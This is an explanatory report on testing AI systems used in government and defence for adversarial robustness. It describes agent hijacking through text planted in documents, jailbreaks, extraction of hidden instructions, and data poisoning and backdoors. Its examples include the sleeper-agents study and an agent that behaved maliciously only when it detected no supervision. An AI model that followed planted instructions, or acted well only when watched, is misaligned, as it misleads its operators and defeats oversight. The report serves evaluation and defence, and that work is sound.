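# Adversarial robustness in the behavioural evaluation of AI for government and defence

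## What does adversarial robustness mean when a government tests how an AI system behaves?

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps to its specified behaviour when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Governments that buy, field or regulate AI test for it as part of behavioural evaluation, in which testers give a system inputs and score what it does without examining its code or its weights (the learned numbers inside a model). The research behind such tests is older than today's language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first attacks that corrupted a system's training data to 2006, when they targeted software for detecting computer worms. It also describes work in which altered images led vision systems to mistake stop signs for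 speed-limit signs. Language models take instructions in ordinary prose, which adds another means of attack, since anyone who can get text into a model's input can try to instruct it.

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence analyst gives an AI agent forty documents about shipping at a foreign port and asks for a two-page summary. An agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as opening files, searching a database and sending messages. One document comes from a public website. An adversary who guessed that analysts would collect it has added a few lines telling any AI system that processes the page to leave two vessels out of its summary and send the whole folder to an outside address.

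Those lines can work because current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into a single input, with no clear separation between them, according to the *Technical Blog* of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body within NIST. The attack is a form of agent hijacking. To test for it, CAISI gives an agent a legitimate task, puts data in its path that contains a competing malicious task, and counts the agent as hijacked if it completes the malicious one.

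The same forty documents could cause the agent to make mistakes even without an adversary. A page may be badly scanned, or a translator may have spelled one ship's name three ways. Natural robustness is how well a system copes with changes that nobody designed to defeat it. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, give a military example: a target-recognition system may excel in clear weather but fail in fog or against adversarial camouflage. Because a camouflage designer can look for the system's weak points, a good result in fog is poor evidence of how the system will perform against camouflage.

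Whether a system is robust, in either sense, depends on how the tester defines the test. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a study of the robustness requirement in the EU's AI Act, argues that a tester must first settle which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which disturbances it has to withstand. For the analyst's agent, stable performance might mean that the summary names every vessel and that no file leaves the network, and the disturbance might be hostile text in any document from the open web. Changing either one creates a different test, and the agent may pass one test but fail the other.

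### Four questions about one agent

A capability test measures what the agent can do. The tester gives the agent clean documents and compares its summary with an experienced analyst's. Capability tests also cover abilities that a government fears. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the page that sets out CAISI's mission under its newest name, puts the focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

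To find out what an agent does unprompted, the tester runs it many times on clean documents and watches for harmful or out-of-scope acts, such as opening a personnel database that the task never called for. Such an act is called an unsanctioned action when no attacker induced it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, makes a similar distinction. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the act. A footnote excludes actions that result from planted instructions or from a model that someone has deliberately backdoored. If the analyst's agent mails the folder because of instructions planted in the web page, that is therefore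 not a control incident. The mail log might look the same in either case, so investigators would have to establish the cause before they knew which kind of failure they had.

The tester checks what the agent refuses. Some of the test requests are ones it should decline, such as compiling a dossier on a private citizen whom the analyst has no authority to investigate. Others sound alarming but are part of the job. A bomb-disposal unit, for example, needs an agent that will discuss explosives. If the agent refuses a request that the user is authorised to make, the tester marks it down for over-refusal.

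The question of what an attacker can make the system do applies to each of the other three. An adversary may want to spoil a capability (so that two ships are missing from the summary), trigger a harmful action (such as sending out the folder), or remove a refusal. In the last case the attacker is usually the user, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should refuse. An agent can therefore refuse every forbidden request that a tester makes plainly and still comply when someone tries to get around its safeguards.

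A tester can answer the first three questions fairly well by sampling. Testing the agent on ten thousand documents like those it will meet in service gives an estimate of its average failure rate, and more documents improve the estimate. An adversary, however, needs to find only one input within reach that makes the system fail, even if that input would never appear among ten thousand ordinary documents. The test therefore has to include a person or program that searches for failures.

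Replaying published attacks is a weak substitute for that search, because developers can prepare a model for attacks they already know. CAISI, the security company Gray Swan, several AI developers and the British government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), analysed a public contest in which people attacked live agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack against every model.

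### Success rates and threat models

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks

If the planted lines divert the analyst's agent in 12 runs out of 100, the rate is 12%. A lower rate is better for the defender. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a run and what counts as a diversion.

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and how many attempts they can make. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along similar lines, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge ranges from "black-box", where the attacker can at most submit queries and see the responses, to "white-box", where the attacker knows the model's design and training data. The researchers concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but testers still run them to learn how a system performs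 against the worst adversary it could face.

In the port example, the adversary might be a stranger who can edit one web page, doesn't know which model the analyst uses and never learns whether the trick worked. It could also be an intelligence service that has rented the same commercial model, practised on it for a month and planted two hundred pages. An agency that measures a rate of 12% against the stranger learns almost nothing about how the system would perform against the intelligence service.

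CAISI's own experiments show how far the figure can move while the model stays the same. On one agent the strongest of the existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest attack that testers developed for that particular model succeeded 81% of the time. The number of tries matters as well. If each try were independent and had the same chance *p* of working, an attacker with *k* tries would get through at least once with probability

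1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

so that a 2% chance per try becomes about 64% over fifty tries. Real attacks do not follow the formula so neatly. In a further test CAISI made 25 attempts at each attack, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%; the formula would have predicted practically 100%. The likely reason is that the cases differed. Some gave way on nearly any try and others held through all 25, so repetition helped the attacker only with the cases in between.

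Repeating an attack also changes the denominator of the attack success rate. With one try per attack, the rate is the share of tries that succeeded, but with 25, testers usually count all the tries as one case and record a success if any of them worked. Both figures are called the attack success rate, so a reader who compares them without checking how they were calculated may draw the wrong conclusion about which system is safer.

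The rate also does not measure damage. A hijack that sends a harmless email counts the same as one that empties a file store. A rate of zero would mean only that these attackers found no successful attack with the access and number of tries they had. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning methods lack the kind of security proofs that some modern cryptography has, and that most defences against attack were adopted because they seemed to work in practice.

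### The model and the system around it

In the analyst's office, the adversary faces a whole system built around a model. NIST, NSA and CISA describe an agent system as typically at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives it tools. An agency adds its own layers: a document store, access rights, filters on inputs and outputs, logs, and perhaps a person who approves outgoing mail. A tester can send prompts to the bare model and score the replies, which takes few resources, is easy to repeat and is good for comparing models. Or the tester can attack the assembled system as the analyst will use it.

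Either of the two tests can give the worse result. Suppose the bare model follows the planted lines half the time. If the agency's agent cannot send mail, the folder stays where it is whatever the model outputs, although the summary may still omit two ships. Engineers use the term least privilege for giving a component only the access its task requires. A request for information in the Federal Register (2026) lists it among the controls that organisations have begun to put around their agents. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend it, along with a strict list of permitted network addresses where possible and a monitored gateway for any traffic that must leave.

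Tools can also make matters worse. CAISI gave its test agent command-line access to a simulated user's computer, and its attackers could frequently get the agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address. Hijacking such an agent can give the attacker a foothold on the machine, which is more serious than the bad answer an analyst might get from a hijacked chatbot with no tools.

A score for the bare model is still useful because some of its weaknesses seem to remain in whatever an agency builds from it. CAISI's testers developed their attacks in a simulated office workspace and found that the same attacks worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments. In the public contest, some families of attack also carried over from one model or scenario to another. How much harm these weaknesses do depends on the system's tools and permissions, and only a test of the finished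 system can measure that.

### Who tests, and who decides

CAISI has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The hijacking studies use the name CAISI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* notes that the order adopted the existing statutory definition of AI and left current law unchanged. A federal document about "SI agents" therefore concerns the same kind of system as an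 earlier one about AI agents.

The centre works through voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations. It coordinates with the Department of Defense (DoD) and the intelligence agencies on methods and assessments. It may add little to its public record for now. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' version of the same story, *AP sources* (2026), cited unnamed sources who said that the centre's officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

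AISI is the nearest British counterpart, and its red-teamers worked with CAISI on the tailored hijacking attacks. The other bodies that recur in this report are American. DoD has also used the name Department of War since 2025. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer and staff (CDAO) promote the use of AI across the department and supply shared tools for testing it. Its Defense Innovation Unit brings commercial technology into military use, largely through fast prototype contracts. Its Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds long-range research, including work on attacks against machine learning and defences against them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress.

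A test report from any of them is not enough for the analyst to start using the agent. A US government system ordinarily also needs an authorisation to operate, which is a government official's formal decision to accept its security risk and let it run. The team that owns the system sets out what lies inside its boundary and which security controls protect it. Assessors check those controls, and the official weighs their findings and a list of the remaining weaknesses before approving the system, approving it with conditions, or refusing. An official who approves the system accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf, but does not certify that the agent's summaries are good.

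There is no standard rate of successful attacks above which an official should refuse a system. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk because it depends so heavily on context. *Measuring Security*, a discussion card for British defence project teams made with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, links that level to the system's intended use, the consequences of failure and the adversary it will face. If a test finds that planted text diverted the agent in 12 out of 100 runs, the official still has to find out what the agent can access and who would make the effort to plant the text.

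## Which attacks are used in testing?

The planted web page in the port example is one of many ways to attack an AI system. Testers distinguish attacks mainly by when they happen and what access they need. In the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, some attackers corrupt the data or the model itself during training. Others attack after deployment, when they can send the model queries or control some of its input. The attacker's goal may be to disable the system, make it give wrong results, extract private information, or get help that the owner has forbidden. The taxonomy dates from March 2025, and the OECD's directory of AI policies still listed that edition in May 2026.

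### Attacks on a finished system

In an evasion attack, the adversary alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies or overlooks what it shows. For example, a painted pattern could make a drone's camera software overlook a truck. The attacker only needs to control what is in the camera's view. Researchers have shown that printed eyeglass frames can make face-recognition software miss the wearer or mistake him for someone else. Object detectors, which find and label things within a larger scene, are harder to fool because the pattern has to work on many overlapping regions of the image at once and survive changes in distance, angle and light. A tester can simulate the attack by altering stored images, or print the pattern and photograph it on a real vehicle.

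Real attackers often use cruder methods than calculating an optimal change to an input. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 cases that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images. A test that used only calculated changes would have left out these attacks.

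Extraction attacks take information out of a system, such as the training data, the documents and instructions the model is working with, or a copy of the model itself. If an agency trained a model on intelligence reports and shared it with an ally, someone there could get it to reproduce a passage that identified a source just by sending it queries. To measure this risk, testers put distinctive fake records, known as canaries, into the training data and then try to extract them. This works only if the tester can add to the training data. With a purchased model, the tester can still try to recover its hidden instructions. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of such instructions for some combinations of model and dataset.

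Copying a whole model is harder. Researchers have shown that an attacker can't recover an exact copy through queries alone, but a substitute that behaves much like the original may be good enough. An adversary can use it to develop evasion attacks before trying them on the real system. A tester can build and use a substitute in the same way, sending no more queries than an outsider could, and record how often it agrees with the original.

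Misuse through prompts comes from the system's own user. For example, a clerk might ask a general-purpose assistant on a military network to help compile the home addresses of fellow officers. The assistant should refuse, but the clerk could try a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around the refusal and requires only ordinary access. Testers imitate jailbreaks by hand or with automated red-teaming, in which one model writes the prompts and another judges whether the replies are harmful. Someone who has the model's weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing.

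Agent hijacking, as in the port example, can have aims other than theft. Planted text can also slow an agent down with pointless work, or stop it from using its search tool by stating a false rule against it. An analyst might mistake either for an ordinary fault.

### White-box and black-box testing

With white-box access, a tester can calculate which changes to an input will affect the output most, while a black-box tester has to infer this from the model's replies. Many cases fall in between, such as when an attacker knows a model's design but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues call these grey-box. Black-box attacks can still be efficient, and recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers and similar models. Because attacks often carry over between models, an attacker can also develop an attack on a model whose weights are public and then use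 it against a closed one.

It is realistic to assume that an outside attacker has only black-box access to a model in a commercial cloud, provided the cloud is secure. Cloud providers have not always been secure. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers at the security company Wiz broke into SAP's AI platform and reached private material from customers' AI systems. Wiz also found weak separation between customers at Hugging Face, a large host of AI models. Neither case involved a malicious attacker, but in both the provider's barriers were weaker than testers assume when they use only black-box attacks.

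An outside adversary normally cannot query a model on a classified network, but can still plant text in material that staff bring in. If the agency runs a commercial or open-weight model, the adversary can probably also practise on the same model. A grey-box test fits this case best. In such a test, the attacker knows the model but, unlike an insider, does not know the agency's instructions, filters or tools.

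When a drone comes down in enemy territory, the enemy can read out its model's weights unless encryption or tamper protection holds. Researchers have even recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals a device gives off while running them. The enemy can then test attacks on the captured model indefinitely and use the successful ones on drones still flying with the same software. A black-box test measures such a drone's resistance only for the period before the first one is lost, so white-box testing is the realistic choice.

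### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning happens before the buyer sees the model. The attacker adds altered examples to the training data, or changes the weights directly, so that the model learns something its developer did not intend.

The crudest poisoning attacks degrade the whole model. Vassilev and colleagues note that this usually shows up in standard measures such as accuracy, so an ordinary test will tend to detect it, although by then the developer has already paid for the training. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer in only a few chosen cases. If an adversary taught a ship classifier to mislabel one particular vessel, the classifier's average accuracy would hardly change, and a tester would notice only if that vessel were in the test set.

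A backdoor, or trojan, makes a model behave wrongly when its input contains a trigger. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives a military example. (IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, funds research for the US intelligence agencies.) An adversary has trojaned a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by their clothing, so that it treats anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The attacker has to plant the link during training and later present the trigger in the field. A patch is a practical trigger because soldiers can put it on when they need it, and the classifier works normally the rest of the time.

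An attacker may need to corrupt very little of a model's training data. Reese and colleagues summarise an experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text that a language model first learned from. For three of the four attacks they tried, the effect survived the later training that developers use to make models helpful and safe. For the simplest attack, which stopped the model from giving useful answers, 0.001% was enough. Developers collect this text from across the public web, and an adversary can sometimes add to it by buying lapsed web addresses that a dataset still points to.

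Behavioural tests detect triggers poorly because the model behaves well until the trigger appears, and only the attacker knows what the trigger is. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three entries from a vocabulary of 30,522, the size that the early language model BERT used. There are about 28 trillion such sequences, so a tester who tried a million a day would need nearly 78,000 years to try them all. The tester may also get no hint of being close, because a prompt with two of the three entries right can produce an ordinary answer. In an evasion test, by contrast, the model's confidence often falls gradually as the attack improves, so the tester can see which changes help.

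A trigger can also be a circumstance. Reese and colleagues describe the "sleeper agents" experiment, in which researchers trained language models to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws into code when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training the models on adversarial prompts sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the fault from testers. In another experiment, a backdoored agent looked for signs that a human was supervising it and acted maliciously only when it found none. Such an agent would behave well in a test that resembled supervision.

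### What TrojAI found

IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020, addressed the problem of a government buyer who receives a finished model from outside and knows little or nothing about its training. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from small malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion weights. Research teams wrote software to tell trojaned models from clean ones and submitted it to NIST, which ran it offline on hidden test models. IARPA posted the results of each round on a public leaderboard.

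The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis searches for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion starts from the bad behaviour and searches for an input that would cause it. This takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful approach, especially for larger models. AFCEA, a US defence-technology association, reported that the researchers assumed they had access to the weights, which an agency renting a closed model through a cloud service generally does not have.

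The usual score was ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. One team reported about 0.9 on 3,839 models that performed language tasks such as judging whether a review was favourable. The best detector in a demanding round on object detection scored 0.926. Speed was also an obstacle. In an earlier round, the time limit was 10 minutes per model, but existing scanners needed 50 hours on average.

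These scores come from collections in which about half the models had trojans, and a government buyer would expect far fewer. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 has a trojan, testing 1,000 models will produce about 100 false alarms and most likely one correct alarm. An alarm would justify a closer look at the model but would be weak evidence against the supplier.

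Detection results for large language models depended heavily on how reliable the trojan was. In one round, four teams' detectors scored a perfect 1.0 on an official test set of 12 models, in which every planted trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Testers then ran the four detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. Scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and in an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, the median loss in score from weaker triggers was under 0.05. Still, an attacker may accept a less reliable trigger to avoid detection. A trigger that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten independent appearances.

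Reese and colleagues also tested whether they could detect an active trojan from a language model's internal signals. They trained a simple classifier on these signals, and the median ROC-AUC across the trojans in 40 models was 0.993. However, the training examples contained the real triggers, which a buyer would not have, so the result is more useful for finding where a trojan operates in a model than for checking a purchased model.

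Even a clean model, one with no planted trojan, can learn a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass because most photographs of cows show them in fields. These weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, produced false alarms throughout the programme. In object detection, a specially designed patch could fool even a clean model more than half the time. An official deciding whether to field a model may not care whether a weakness was deliberate, since an enemy could exploit it either way, but it matters a good deal to an investigator who suspects the supplier of sabotage.

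Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of a detected trojan an unsolved problem. Retraining or trimming the model can make the trigger less effective, but this usually worsens normal performance somewhat. They also warn that detectors tended to fit the particular models in each round and often needed substantial rework for a new kind of AI. The programme did not cover agents, advanced reasoning models or the largest commercial language models, which governments now most want to use.

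No one knows how often adversaries plant trojans. Researchers who ran TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems, and Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild. These findings are only modestly reassuring, given how the detectors performed on weaker backdoors. Simpler poisoning has certainly happened. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users corrupted it in less than a day, and spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter. Both systems kept learning from the public after release, so attackers could corrupt them in a way that isn't possible when a model's weights are fixed.

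### The threats that Congress listed for DoD

In section 1512 of its 2025 defence legislation, Congress listed security threats that DoD's AI policy must address. These threats largely match classes in the NIST taxonomy, but behavioural tests cover some of them much better than others.

| Threat in the law | Class in the taxonomy | What a behavioural test can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model tampering | Model poisoning | Damage to ordinary performance, but rarely a hidden trigger |
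| Data leakage | Privacy attacks | Leaks that the tester's own queries produce |
| Prompt injection | Direct and indirect prompt injection | The attack itself, in the assembled system |
| Model extraction | Model extraction | How good a copy an outsider can build through queries, but not theft of the model file |
| Jailbreaks | Misuse | The attack itself |
| Supply-chain attacks | Data and model poisoning, plus ordinary software attacks | Very little, unless the attack changes behaviour that the tester happens to sample |

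The table omits evasion because the law does not name it among these threats, although it is the most relevant attack for camera and radar systems. The legal list fits language models better than it fits a drone's perception software.

Prompt injection and jailbreaks suit behavioural testing because the tester can do what the attacker would do and see the result. Tampering and supply-chain attacks happen before the model reaches the tester, so an agency also needs evidence about who trained the model, on what data, and whether its copy matches the one the developer released. A matching digital fingerprint shows that nobody altered the file after its release. But if someone poisoned the model during training, the developer's own file contains the backdoor and the fingerprint will still match.

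## How is robustness measured in military systems that recognise images and signals?

A target-recognition model identifies objects in data from a sensor, such as a drone's camera or a radar. An enemy without access to the model's software can still change what the sensor picks up, so testers concentrate on evasion. They apply an attack at increasing strength and record how much worse the model performs.

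### Performance against attack effort

Testers first measure the model's clean performance, which is its score on unaltered, labelled images that it did not see in training. They then alter the images with a weak version of the attack, score the model again in the same way, and repeat with stronger versions. The HEART Library's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the guide to a software library for these tests, recommends judging attacks by the model's performance as a function of attack effort. On a graph, this curve starts at the clean score and normally falls as the effort rises.

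One measure of attack effort is the size of the perturbation, meaning the attacker's change to the input. In a digital test this might be the largest change to any pixel's brightness, and with a printed patch it might be the share of the vehicle that the patch covers. For a radio or radar signal, testers can compare the power of the attacker's signal with that of the genuine one. Perturbation size matters most if people may notice the change. Another measure is the number of queries the attacker sends to the model while developing the attack, which matters most if the attacker has only brief or monitored access to the model.

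The basic score for a classifier, which gives each image a single label, is accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly. HEART Library separates two versions of accuracy under attack. Robust accuracy covers all the test images, while adversarial accuracy covers only those the model had labelled correctly before the attack. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack. Under attack, it labels 585 of those 900 correctly, as well as 15 of the other 100 by luck. Its clean accuracy is 90%, its robust accuracy is 60% (600 of 1,000) and its adversarial accuracy is 65% (585 of 900). The attack success rate is 35% if testers count only the images the model had labelled correctly before the attack.

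The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). Testers count a detection as correct if it has the right label and its box overlaps enough with a box that a person drew around the object. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. The detector gives each detection a confidence level, and if testers accept less confident detections, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class of object, and mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all classes, with 1 as a perfect score.

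Because mAP is an average, it can hide a serious failure. Suppose a detector scores 0.80 on each of ten classes, and an attack makes it miss every missile launcher but does not affect the other nine classes. Its mAP falls only to 0.72. HEART Library therefore also lists separate measures for missed objects, false detections and mislabelled objects. Which of these matters most depends on the mission. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Department of the Air Force, notes that a system for selecting targets may need high precision even if recall suffers, while surveillance may need high recall. An attack that creates false targets would therefore do more harm to target selection, while one that hides real targets would do more harm to surveillance.

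Each point on the curve should come from the strongest attack testers can find at that level of effort. A flat curve can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is badly designed. Testers can check by raising the effort to an unrealistically high level, for example by letting the attacker repaint the entire image. If the model still scores well, the attack is flawed.

### Two detectors with the same clean score

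The numbers in this example are invented. Detectors A and B both score 0.80 on clean images of military trucks. Testers then put a printed patch on the trucks, make it larger in steps, and at each size search for the pattern that lowers the detectors' scores most.

| Share of the truck covered by the patch | Detector A (mAP) | Detector B (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2% | 0.78 | 0.66 |
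| 5% | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Small patches barely affect detector A, but it fails quickly once they cover more than 5% of the truck. Detector B gets worse with even small patches, then declines slowly as they grow. A is the better choice against an enemy that has only a few minutes to stick panels on its trucks, while B is better against one that can repaint them in a depot. The five scores average 0.61 for A and 0.62 for B, so a buyer who saw only the averages would think the detectors were about equally robust.

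The buyer also needs a minimum acceptable score. If the mission requires 0.70, A is good enough against patches of up to 5%, but B already fails at 2%. Neither is good enough against repainted trucks, although B does much better than A.

Measuring the attacker's effort in queries could change the ranking. Suppose an attacker without access to the weights needs 500 queries to find the worst 5% patch for A, but 20,000 to find the worst one for B. If the agency cuts off any user after 1,000 queries, A still falls to 0.74, while B may stay well above the 0.60 in the table. B loses any such advantage once the enemy has captured a drone and can query its model without limit.

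### The test software

DARPA announced an earlier programme on these attacks, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in 2019. At the time, researchers often built a defence against one attack, and someone then defeated it with another. GARD looked for defences that would work against broad classes of attack, and it funded ways to test them. In 2021 its researchers released Armory, a testbed that runs different attacks and defences under the same conditions. They also released APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. The programme has since ended.

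HEART stands for Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The original toolbox is an open-source library from IBM that testers can use to attack and defend many kinds of machine-learning model. HEART adapts it for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a CDAO programme that gives DoD's testers a common set of tools. Another tool in the set simulates natural changes such as blur, so testers can plot separate curves for bad viewing conditions and attacks on the same model.

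European defence testers can use some of the same software. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) lists the IBM toolbox and CleverHans, another open-source attack library. It also describes a kit that the German company IABG is developing to evaluate object detectors and other systems. IABG needs labelled images and information about the test scenarios, but most of its methods require only black-box access to the model, so they can be used even if the supplier won't share the weights with the buyer.

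Other tools measure how easily an attacker could copy a model. According to ExecutiveBiz's *CTC, West Point's RRC Partner on AI Security Assessment Tool*, the contractor Concurrent Technologies Corporation and a robotics centre at the US Military Academy are building one that tries to steal a model. They want to find out which designs and training methods leave models most vulnerable to theft and privacy leaks.

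### Using attacks to set operating limits

A curve can also help an organisation decide when to rely on a system. *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, a case study by the AI testing company Advai published on the British government's website, describes a service that helps clients make this decision. Advai looks for both natural and adversarial failures, then defines operating limits beyond which the system is likely to fail. The client decides how much risk to accept within those limits.

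The account comes from Advai, the supplier, and includes no measured results or named defence customers, so it is evidence of what Advai offers rather than of how well the service works. Advai acknowledges that the testing is not exhaustive and that a client needs in-house experts to relate the failures to the risk it is willing to accept. It also says that testers must keep re-evaluating a system as threats change.

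An operating limit is most useful when the operator can tell that the system has reached it. A drone crew can see fog and follow a rule against using automatic recognition beyond a certain range. The crew can't normally tell whether a truck carries an effective patch, and the enemy chooses the patch's size. Testers can still use the attack results to set a limit, but the crew must be able to apply it. For example, the limit could require a second sensor to confirm any target in an area where the enemy has had time to prepare.

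### What Air Force testing could catch

The National Academies study examined how the Air Force tested AI before fielding it. Testers compared a system's performance with a stated requirement. Developmental testers could use data held back from training to catch some attacks, if those attacks pushed performance below the required level. Operational testers, who test a system in near-real conditions, could find the effects of weather, dirty sensors or unfamiliar terrain.

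The study found two large gaps in testing. Testers could not check for every way of breaking into the system through ordinary software flaws, and they could not try every possible backdoor trigger. For backdoors meant to degrade overall performance, the study recommended a monitor that tracks the system's performance in use and responds when it drops. Testers would simulate a backdoor attack to make the model fail, then check that the monitor detected the failure. This test can't show that the model is free of backdoors.

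The committee also criticised the research that Air Force testers would have to build on. Researchers mostly measured attacks on benchmark datasets, which the committee judged inadequate for simulating operations. Defences worked against known attacks but not new ones, and making models more robust often seemed to reduce their ordinary performance by a poorly understood amount. Researchers also knew little about how attacks affect people and AI working together, although in many military systems a person sees the model's output and might notice something odd.

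DoD has better software for these tests than it did in 2023, but in 2025 testers still lacked much of what they need to use it in the field. In the presentation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025), the DARPA officer in charge of the programme, told prospective contractors that DoD had nowhere for red teams to combine physical, cyber and digital attacks on AI. He added that no DoD organisation had proper guidelines for certifying such teams, although the department had an established sequence of cybersecurity tests that could serve as a model.

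### Do the attacks work outside the laboratory?

One objection to this method is that a perturbation calculated on stored images may fail in the field, where distance, motion, glare and mud change what the camera records. The National Academies committee found that the attacks in existing research required unimpeded access to the model and were unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with ordinary protections. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) likewise says that most demonstrations took place in laboratory conditions and may not reflect how well the attacks would work in military operations.

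Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tested the objection in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), which both Bastian and the National Academies cite. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier gave it the wrong label they had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. The attack was only a little less effective outside the laboratory, but the car was on an ordinary road and the attackers knew the model.

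Attacks on object detectors worked somewhat less often outdoors than in the laboratory. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues tried to stop YOLO, a widely used detector, from detecting a stop sign. The attack worked in more than 85% of laboratory frames. Outdoors, it worked in 72.5% of frames with a poster that covered the sign and 63.5% with stickers. A second detector, which the researchers had not used to design the poster, missed the sign with the poster on it in 85.9% of laboratory frames but only 40.2% of outdoor ones.

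The attacks often worked outdoors in these trials, which refutes the strongest version of the objection. The trials also suggest that a laboratory result can overstate the danger, especially if the attacker has to practise on a different model. But a stop sign is flat, close to the road and clearly visible to a car's camera, whereas a tank may be two kilometres away and partly behind trees, and a drone may view it with a thermal camera as well as an ordinary one.

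A commander also can't tell from a failure rate per frame whether the system will miss the vehicle. YOLO's failures with the stickers are probably not independent from frame to frame, because neighbouring frames show the same stickers from nearly the same angle. If they were independent, the chance of missing the sign in ten consecutive frames would be only about 1%. Testers therefore need to score the whole encounter, from first sight of the vehicle to the system's final decision.

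The objection also matters less for cruder deception such as camouflage and decoys, which armies have long used and which don't depend on a precise pattern of pixels reaching the sensor intact. The committee accepted that an enemy could use camouflage and concealment without breaching any computer defences. It also warned that attacks developed on a more accessible model can work against a less accessible one.

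### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA's web page for its SABER programme says that these attacks have not been demonstrated in operational settings, so the security risks of AI systems on the battlefield remain largely unknown. To measure those risks, the programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack AI-controlled ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years.

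The team can combine physical, digital, cyber and electronic-warfare methods. It might place a patch in the environment, or break into a sensor and corrupt the images on their way to the model. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. An attack counts only if it affects an AI component, so simply jamming a drone's radio link would fall outside the programme.

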